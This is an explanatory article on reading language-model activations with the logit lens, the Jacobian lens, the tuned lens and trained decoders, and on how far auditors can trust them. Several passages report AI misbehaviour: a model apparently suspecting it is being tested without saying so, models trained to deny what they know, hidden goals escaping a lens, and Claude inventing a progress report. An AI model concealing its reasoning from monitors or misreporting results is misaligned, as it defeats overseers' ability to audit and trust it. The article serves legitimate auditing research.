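# Reading a language model's internal states with its own components or with a trained decoder

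## What a readout of a language model is, and where its parts come from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In between, it computes long lists of numbers that a person cannot interpret just by looking at them. Over the past several years, researchers have built methods that turn these numbers into words, scores or labels.

Auditors, who examine models for dangerous or hidden behaviour, want such methods because a model's internal state can contain information that its output leaves out. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes safety tests in which the internal states of its model Claude suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it had not written this in its output.

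Some methods use what the model already has, such as its output vocabulary or its ability to answer questions, while others add a component that researchers train afterwards. Both kinds can mislead an auditor, but they tend to do so in different ways.

### From tokens to scores

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The largest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers.

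Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling inside the layer:

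$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added to it. Every layer reads the vector and adds to it, so its value at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This vector is called the residual stream. It holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer it holds what the model needs for its prediction.

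To turn the last vector into a prediction, the model first applies the final normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the vector into one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A very small model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose its activations have two numbers and its vocabulary has two tokens, with the unembedding rows "Mars" = (1, 0) and "red" = (0, 1). To score a token, the model multiplies the activation by that token's row, number by number, and adds up the products. The activation (2, 1) gives "Mars" a score of 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and "red" a score of 2×0 + 1×1 = 1. The ranked list is therefore "Mars", then "red", and softmax gives them 73% and 27%. (A common form of normalization would first divide both numbers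 by about 1.58. The order would stay the same and the probabilities would move to 65% and 35%.)

GPT-2 does the same multiplication with 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. Because there are far more rows than dimensions, the rows cannot all point in unrelated directions as they do in the toy model, so an activation that scores high on one token also scores fairly high on tokens with similar rows.

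Training fits the unembedding matrix to vectors from the last layer, but a researcher can also apply it to a vector from a middle layer. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a course page on interpretability, does this with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". From earlier to later layers, the top-ranked token is "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

### A scale from native to external

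That list of words is a readout. In general, a readout is any map from an activation to something a person can read.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) showed that several popular readouts share one form. Each multiplies the activation $x$ by a dictionary $D$ and applies a simple function $\sigma$, giving $z = \sigma(xD)$, where each entry of $z$ is the strength of one readable feature. The methods differ in where $D$ comes from. It can be the model's own unembedding matrix, that matrix with a trained correction in front, a large dictionary learned from scratch, or a single learned direction.

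Readouts that answer in whole sentences do not fit this formula, but the same question of origin applies to them. The readouts an auditor is likely to meet run as follows, from those that learn nothing outside the subject model (the model whose activations the auditor is reading) to those that learn the most:

1. The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer activation, with nothing fitted.
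2. The Jacobian lens does the same after multiplying the activation by a matrix averaged from the model's own gradients, which measure how a small change at a middle layer alters the final one.
3. The model's own reports are the answers it gives when an auditor asks it, in ordinary text, about its internal state.
4. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), puts a trained map for each layer in front of the unembedding matrix, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.
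5. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict one property, such as whether a statement is true.
6. A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which people or other models must label afterwards.
7. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers fine-tune, or train further, to answer questions about activations inserted into its input.
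8. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of trained models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other rebuilds the activation from the description.

The eight readouts lie on a scale, and neighbours on it can be close. For convenience, the first three are usually called native readouts and the other five external decoders.

The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens add about the same number of values to a readout. For a model the size of GPT-2, each needs a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix at every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, computes each matrix by averaging measurements of the subject model's behaviour over a thousand prompts. The tuned lens's matrices are instead optimized towards a target that researchers picked. Only the tuned lens therefore has an objective of its own, which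 could make its reading differ from what the layer contains.

The two decoders at the far end of the list are trained the most, but they usually start as copies of the subject model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their decoder on about a million examples. They compared it with Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts an activation into a prompt and lets the unmodified model continue the text. They describe Patchscopes as an untrained oracle with the original weights. One round of fine-tuning therefore moves the same network from the native end of the scale to the external end.

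Natural language autoencoders rely more on material from outside the subject model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that training was unstable when it started from plain copies of the subject model. The copy that wrote the descriptions had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token, and it produced nonsense. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the source text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The style of those summaries, short paragraphs under topic headings, persisted through the rest of training.

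Barez and colleagues report that starting from a copy of the subject model usually works better than starting from another model. They take this as a sign that the subject model already encodes much of what a reader of its activations needs. Their survey calls the general idea the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model interpreting itself can reach internal information that an outside observer of its behaviour cannot reliably recover. The evidence is mixed. Some models can detect a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but in one experiment the survey cites, models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) no better than they predicted that of other models.

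### Decodable and used

A postmark shows where a letter was posted, but the recipient may reply without looking at it. In that case, a different postmark would not change the reply, though a different text would. The place of posting can be decoded from the envelope, but the reply doesn't use it.

Information in an activation is decodable if some readout can recover it, and the model uses it if changing it changes what the model does. An activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a probe's accuracy measures whether information is available in the activation, not its causal role.

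To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers edit an activation and let the remaining layers run. Three edits are common, shown here on the toy activation (2, 1). Ablation removes a direction, so removing "Mars" leaves (0, 1). Steering adds a direction, so adding two units of "red" gives (2, 3). Swapping exchanges the amounts of two directions, which gives (1, 2). Each of these edits puts "red" at the top of the list.

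The Jacobian lens paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed its top answer from 8 to 6, so the model was using what the lens had found.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and set it four kinds of task. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all four, so an auditor with only the readout would have seen no difference between them. But swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author in that language (García Márquez became Victor Hugo), and had no effect when the model had to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish, or notice a French sentence inserted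 in the middle. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

A model's answer can also depend on information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the model's answer, even though probes could recover little of the count from those vectors. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at the same positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

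### What an auditor can lose

A native readout can inherit the biases and blind spots of the model parts it uses. In a well-known case discussed on the Northeastern course page, researchers apply the logit lens to a model translating from French to Chinese, and the middle layers decode to English words. The model may be working through English, or the unembedding matrix, having been trained mostly on English text, may turn almost any vector into English tokens. Swapping the decoded words for others can help to decide between these explanations. In the Jacobian lens paper, Claude had to give the antonym of "small" in Chinese, and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the character for "long". For that prompt, the English reading reflected something the model used, but this may not hold for other models and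 prompts.

Blind spots are harder to notice because the readout shows nothing. To continue a passage with lines of fixed width, Claude has to keep track of how many characters it has written, and it breaks the lines at about the right place. The Jacobian lens paper found essentially no numbers in the lens during this task, so the model was using information that the lens could not display. Numbers appeared once the question called for the count.

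A model's own reports can also be unreliable because developers can train it to withhold information. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to tailor answers to the user's gender and to deny knowing it when asked.

An auditor who uses a native readout therefore risks missing a finding or getting a distorted one. A hidden goal that never appears in the output vocabulary stays in the model, and the auditor may then approve the model with more confidence than if nobody had looked inside.

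The typical error with an external decoder is a false finding, because a trained decoder can report structure that the subject model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) examined a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were only on the probe's list changed 6% of the answers, while removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27%.

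Decoders that write sentences can also add content of their own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflect the describing model's world knowledge more than the subject model's. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Natural language autoencoders also confabulate, writing fluent statements that the activation does not support. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the passage is about a historical dynasty, and the description may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

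An auditor can catch the invented king by checking the passage, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this point to the claim that a model believes it is being tested. An activation that encoded only the prompt's artificial look or a benchmark's formatting would respond to the same experiments in the same way.

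A false finding can also lead developers to spend weeks searching the training data for the source of a trait the model never had, or to retrain the model to remove it. After a few false findings, they may be slower to act on a correct one.

Both errors can occur at either end of the scale. The word "Spanish" in the continuation task came from a native readout, and an auditor could easily have mistaken it for something the model was using there. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can lack an entry for a concept, and its reading will then omit that concept.

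## Reading the middle layers with the model's own output vocabulary

The readouts that take the least effort need no labels or training. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both pass a vector from the middle of the network through the model's own last step to produce a ranked list of words for any layer and token position.

### The logit lens

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist described the logit lens in 2020, in a blog post called *interpreting GPT*. The procedure has four steps:

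1. Run the model on a prompt and save the activation at every layer and position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to a saved activation.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per token.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

With $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, this is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

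The post applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The guesses from the middle layers were often wrong but plausible. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million", where the abstract has "billion". After the fragment "aut", it showed "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" only in later ones.

It is a little surprising that the lens works, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, which would make the lens's output meaningless. nostalgebraist's explanation is that each layer adds to the running vector, so keeping the same coordinates from layer to layer is the easiest thing to learn. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

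The coordinates persist only in part, however. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's true output in terms of a middle-layer activation:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\big)\Big)$$

Here $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, and $L$ is the last layer. The logit lens sets the sum to zero, which treats every later layer as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. The error is small near the end of the network, where little of the sum is left, but in an early layer the sum contains most of the model's computation.

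Belrose and colleagues identify two problems with the logit lens. First, if the later layers' updates do not average out to zero, the model can come to rely on their average as a constant. The logit lens leaves that constant out, so the resulting vector is unlike those the unembedding matrix received in training. Second, the pattern of which numbers in an activation vary together differs between layers. The difference grows with the distance between the layers, and the pattern often changes sharply at the last one. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

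### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens replaces the later layers with a matrix that approximates their average effect.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector when the $j$-th number of the middle-layer vector rises slightly. Because attention moves information forward, a change at position $t$ can affect the final vector at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The lens averages over all of these, and over many prompts:

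$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p,\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $z_{t'}$ is the final vector at position $t'$, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $p$ is the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. To read an activation, the auditor multiplies it by this matrix and then proceeds as before:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

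If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The toy model with two tokens shows the difference. Its unembedding rows are "Mars" = (1, 0) and "red" = (0, 1). Suppose that the later layers, on average, exchange the two numbers of an activation, so that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the activation is (0, 2). The logit lens gives "Mars" a score of 0 and "red" a score of 2, so "red" comes first. The Jacobian lens first computes $J$ times (0, 2), which is (2, 0), and now "Mars" comes first. At this layer the model stores "Mars" in the second number, and only the lens that accounts for the exchange can read it correctly.

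Something similar happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose layers Gurnee and colleagues number from 0 to 100 as percentages of depth. On a prompt where the intermediate step is the planet Mars and the answer is "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as it moved up the layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

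Computing the matrices takes no optimization:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the activations at every layer.
2. Pick one of the numbers in the final vector, and work backwards through the network (the same calculation that training uses) to find how sensitive it is to every number at every earlier layer.
3. Average these sensitivities over the token positions. The result is one row of the matrix for each layer.
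4. Repeat for every number in the final vector, then for every prompt, and average the matrices over the prompts.

In practice, the team stopped one layer short of the end for Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The standard procedure uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which requires 1.6 million backward passes for a model the size of GPT-2, with vectors of 1,600 numbers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens built from only ten sequences outperformed the other lenses they tried, and that more data brought only modest gains. Ten sequences would require 16,000 passes for the GPT-2-sized model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that once the matrices exist, reading an activation takes a single matrix product.

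### What the averaging keeps and loses

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what the activation represents with how the model uses it on that prompt. For example, a little more "Mars" in the activation may make the model more likely to write "red", but only because the prompt asks about a planet's colour.

In the toy model, suppose one prompt asks for the colour, and a small push along the second number raises "Mars" and "red" equally. A second prompt is about the planet's ice caps, and the same push raises "Mars" but lowers "red". The two Jacobians are

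$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With only the first matrix, the lens would read (0, 2) as a tie between "Mars" and "red". The average of the two matrices is the earlier $J$, with which the lens reads (0, 2) as "Mars". In an average over a thousand prompts, the particular uses of a concept tend to cancel, leaving the model's general disposition to output the word.

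Averaging over later positions also makes a lens more likely to find words that the model will probably output later but not next. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review of the paper that he wrote at Anthropic's request. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", several tokens before the word is likely to come next.

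*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that directions survive the averaging if their effect grows across the layers and stays consistent across positions and contexts. Measurements on several open models agreed with the theory. A direction that matters only in unusual contexts could therefore fade from the average, and an auditor looking for rare behaviour could miss it.

Some researchers average the Jacobian differently. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's strength comes from a small share of position pairs, and proposes leaving out the rest, which it treats as noise. A variant described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices.

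The J-lens also gives every token a direction at each layer, which is the token's row in $W_U J_\ell$. In the toy model, these J-lens vectors are (0, 1) for "Mars" and (1, 0) for "red". A real vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so any activation can be built from enough J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive coefficients. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space.

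Most activations lie partly outside the J-space. If the toy model allows only one vector at a time, the closest J-space point to the activation (1, 2) is (0, 2), or two units of "Mars", and the remainder (1, 0) lies outside the J-space. The paper's title comes from its argument that the J-space resembles the global workspace of neuroscience, a small shared store from which many processes in the brain can read. In the review, Nanda takes no position on that comparison but accepts that models keep intermediate results in a store of this kind and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it.

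### Favoured tokens and echoes of the prompt

Both lenses use the unembedding matrix, so both tend to favour some tokens whatever the activation contains. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in the logit lens by averaging the probability it gives each token across a large body of text, then comparing that with the same average for the model's final output. An unbiased lens could still be wrong in individual cases, but its averages would match the model's.

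On GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means the lens gave a typical token in the model's output roughly 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability that the model gave it, and gave other tokens more. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes from one family, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

An auditor can spot this bias by running the lens on unrelated texts. If a word ranks high on recipes and weather reports, its high rank on a suspicious transcript is weak evidence about that transcript.

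The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token itself. This is easy to notice on ordinary text because the readout repeats the prompt, but it can mislead an auditor when the prompt contains the word they are looking for. If a test scenario mentions "sabotage" and the lens shows "sabotage", the lens may only be repeating the input. Concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, such as "spider" in the earlier question about webs, are better evidence.

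### English words for other languages

As the French-to-Chinese example showed, English words in a readout can come from the model or from the output vocabulary, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. The lenses also often show the target language spelled in Latin letters.

Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, asked Llama-2 7B to translate the French word for "door" into Hindi. Between layers 20 and 29, the logit lens intermittently showed pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the Hindi script appeared. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found the same pattern when models converted Malayalam words into five other scripts, including Arabic and Greek.

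The output vocabulary could produce such a pattern even if the model's activations don't favour English. Nanda's review points out that the English and foreign tokens for one word probably have similar unembedding rows, and that the English rows may be slightly longer. Suppose the row for "big" is (1.2, 0) and the row for its Chinese equivalent is (1, 0). An activation of (2, 0), which favours neither language, then scores 2.4 for "big" and 2.0 for the Chinese word, and any activation with a positive first coordinate would also rank "big" higher.

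Tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) add to the problem. Gurgurov and colleagues note that newer ones, such as Llama 3's, split Hindi characters into bytes, which makes the lens output fragmentary. In such a model, most of the readable entries would be in Latin letters regardless of what the model was doing internally.

Experiments that change the model's activations also point to a real preference. Gurgurov and colleagues computed the average difference between activations on Hindi or Arabic text in its own script and on the same text in Latin script. Adding this difference during generation made the model switch to Latin script, including in languages not used to compute it. Copying the outputs of five late attention heads from a run in Hindi script into a run in Latin script was enough to switch the output to Hindi script. The team found no comparably small set of heads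 for Latin script, which seems closer to a default.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compared the logit lens, layer by layer, with this kind of copying. On prompts that went from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words rose from 1% of the lens's probability at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. On prompts that went from English to Russian, Cyrillic letters stayed at 10% or less until layer 23. In the copying experiments, the changes occurred at mostly the same layers, so the lens was tracking something that affected the output.

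Saji and colleagues took activations from prompts about elephants and inserted them into a prompt that asked for the Hindi word for "sun". When they did this from an early enough layer, the model wrote the Hindi word for "elephant", and it made little difference whether the elephant prompts used a native script or Latin letters. This suggests that the model holds the concept in a form that several languages share, and that the lens displays it as whichever token fits best. A preference for Latin script therefore doesn't mean that the concept is an English word, and the meaning of a word in the readout is better evidence of the concept than its language is.

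The favoured language also depends on the model. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found many Chinese tokens in the readouts of Qwen-3, a Chinese model, and mostly Japanese ones in those of CAT-Thinking, a Japanese-trained model. The paper treats its logit-lens results as suggestive only. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Chinese, Japanese and German terms dominated the top 100 tokens. The researchers had to add translations to their search word lists because searching only for English words would have missed many of the hits.

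The pull towards English can be useful. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) studied a model that wrote its reasoning in an encoded form. From the middle layers onwards, the logit lens showed the plain English for the word the model was about to complete, and was most accurate around layer 58. A small language model could then turn these tokens into a readable paragraph.

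### Concepts without a token of their own

Both lenses can only display entries in the vocabulary, so a concept that takes two or more tokens to write appears as fragments, if at all. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". At layer 24 the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token alone doesn't distinguish "black hole" from other phrases, such as "black coffee".

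Adding the vectors for the pieces does not solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same sum. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens gives each word its own direction, but only for words on a list prepared in advance. Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens instead starts from the J-lens fragments. It has the model complete a fragment such as "black" into several candidate phrases, computes a vector for each phrase, and finds the one that best matches the original activation.

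On 2,400 test prompts and five open models, this method put the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time on average. Most failures occurred because the first step didn't propose the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates, the scoring step put it in the top ten in at least 80% of cases on every model, so the activation usually held enough information to recognize the phrase.

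The concepts this method can show depend on the model's vocabulary. A single Chinese token can stand for a whole phrase, and Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found several in Qwen 3.6 27B that mean roughly "what does this mean". The J-lens showed these tokens on ambiguous text such as crossword clues and lines of poetry, and showed them much less often when the researchers added a clarification. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it replied to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the egg's nutritional value instead of pointing out the pun, as it had before. The results are preliminary and the quoted replies were hand-picked. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar states, which no single English token can name.

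A list of words also does not show how the words are related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight". The lens does not show whether the model has combined these words into a sentence, though a reader will naturally do so. A readout such as "user", "deceive" and "help" could be assembled into sentences with very different implications for an audit.

### Layers and positions that do not read

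In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. The logit lens has the same problem in early layers, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found an example when Llama continued a French sentence. It is hard to tell whether the early layers represent nothing that words can express, or whether they do and the lens fails to decode it.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change in the model that they could measure without the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. The J-lens also begins to give sensible words around this layer, so the model itself does change there. But the experiment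 leaves open whether earlier layers contain readable concepts in another form.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a version of the J-lens that changes how the backward calculation passes through the network. This version gives clearer readouts in earlier layers and finds some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses. This suggests that at least part of the noise in the J-lens's early readouts comes from the method.

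Even in the middle layers, some positions give token lists that nobody can interpret. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the cause is noise in the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or real content that people fail to recognize. They also have not measured how often this happens. An auditor therefore has a lot of freedom to pick out the positions that make sense. Deciding beforehand which positions to read would reduce that freedom.

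In the last few layers, from about layer 92 onwards, the J-lens readout is clear but mostly shows what the model is about to write, which the auditor can see anyway. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then switched in the final layers to "edly", the rest of the word. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in earlier layers too, so it helps to compare every readout with the model's actual output.

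### What lies outside the J-space

At any layer, the J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in Claude's activations (how much they differ from one another). Much of the remaining variance seems to come from keeping track of grammar and text layout, and the small share inside the J-space can have a large effect, so the lens does not necessarily miss 90% of what matters.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as working out which country a description refers to. They built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it for the inside part of another concept's direction changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when they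 swapped the outside parts. When they swapped the outside parts while also holding the concept's J-space content fixed, the rate fell to 6%.

Other abilities hardly depend on the J-space. The team removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text were essentially unaffected. The paper calls the processing behind these unaffected tasks automatic.

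Automatic processing can use a fact that the lens does not show, as with the line widths earlier. Similarly, Claude supplied an adjective where a passage called for one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. An auditor can therefore bring information into view by asking about it, but the resulting readout does not establish what the model was doing before the question was added.

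### How far an auditor can rely on the lenses

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens as an additional tool for auditors but do not call it sufficient. It takes little enough compute that auditors can run it over many transcripts and flag some for review. But they warn that if training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, the behaviour might become automatic and not appear in the J-space. A plan whose main concept has no single-token name might not show up clearly either.

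In a review, Nanda rates the J-lens as clearly useful for coming up with explanations for strange behaviour, but less clearly useful for confirming them. Nanda expects many false positives, some of them from auditors misreading the words it produces, and would not be surprised if the lens failed to help in a given investigation. Nanda adds that basically no existing interpretability method meets a higher standard.

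The J-lens suggested an explanation for Claude Opus 4.5's behavior in one case that impressed Nanda. An automated auditor let Claude search for recent interpretability research and returned made-up results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude ignored them in its answer and reported invented progress instead. From the transcript alone, Claude appears to be covering up bad news. But when applied to the text of the search results, the J-lens produced "fake", "injection", "fraud" and the Chinese character for "fake". This suggested that Claude had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. Nanda admits that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. Inventing a progress report is still a problem, but a different one from hiding real news.

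How well the lens works on other models is less certain. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors, both when reading the intermediate concepts and when swapping them. When they tested whether the model would report a swapped concept, they found a weak positive effect. The division into layers was visible but less clear than in Claude.

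The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes in the setup or to a weaker model. On factual questions with an intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better. The questions may have been too easy. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, swapping "France" also changes the representation of "Paris", so the experiment cannot show that the model reasoned from one to the other.

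*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a worse outcome. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, both with 30 sequences and with 150. In the first layer tested, it ranked the answer 11,184th. Poor next-word prediction need not count against the J-lens, since Gurnee and colleagues found that it also predicted Claude's output worse than the logit lens did, and they regard this as an advantage. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task where the theory behind it predicts it should do better. The post also takes up a reader's suggestion that the J-lens partly reflects how common each token is. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and nobody yet knows how large a model must be to have a J-space like Claude's.

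An auditor with a new model can check this before starting. Nanda's review recommends testing a newly fitted J-lens on questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning and whose intermediate steps are known. Fitting a lens is manageable even for large models. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia fitted one for a 397-billion-parameter model from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

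## Fitting a translation for each layer and what it adds

The logit lens leaves out what the later layers would add to an activation, and the Jacobian lens replaces those layers with their average response to small changes. The tuned lens learns its replacement from examples. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023, partly to get readable output from models on which the logit lens had failed. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on the same prompts. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's output but the worst at finding intermediate steps that the model hadn't written out.

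### A translator for each layer

Each layer gets its own translator, which consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a fixed vector $b_\ell$, called the bias:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, called the bias. The matrix converts the coordinates of the middle layer into those of the last one. The bias accounts for the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out.

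In the toy model whose later layers exchange the two numbers of an activation, training would produce the same exchange matrix that the Jacobian lens computes. The two lenses differ when the later layers do more than rearrange numbers, for example when they compute an answer.

Training leaves the language model itself unchanged. The translators start as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final probabilities $p$ and the lens's probabilities $q$, averaged over a large body of text:

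$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as the lens gives less probability to tokens to which the model gives high probability. Belrose and colleagues needed 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took under an hour on eight GPUs. Training needs no labelled data because the target is the model's own prediction. For the same reason, training does not reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model has not learned. Learning such facts is a known problem with probes.

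But this target can penalize an accurate reading. Suppose a middle layer holds "Mars", and the model's final output gives "red" 75% and "Mars" 25%. A reading with the same percentages gets no penalty, and an even split gets a penalty of 0.19 bits. A reading with "Mars" at 75% and "red" at 25% gets a penalty of 0.79 bits, although it describes the middle layer best. Training therefore pushes the translator towards the final answer whenever the activation contains some sign of it.

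### What the tuned lens corrected

The logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but the tuned lens gave plausible predictions in earlier layers. The tuned lens also worked on BLOOM, and it was much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens.

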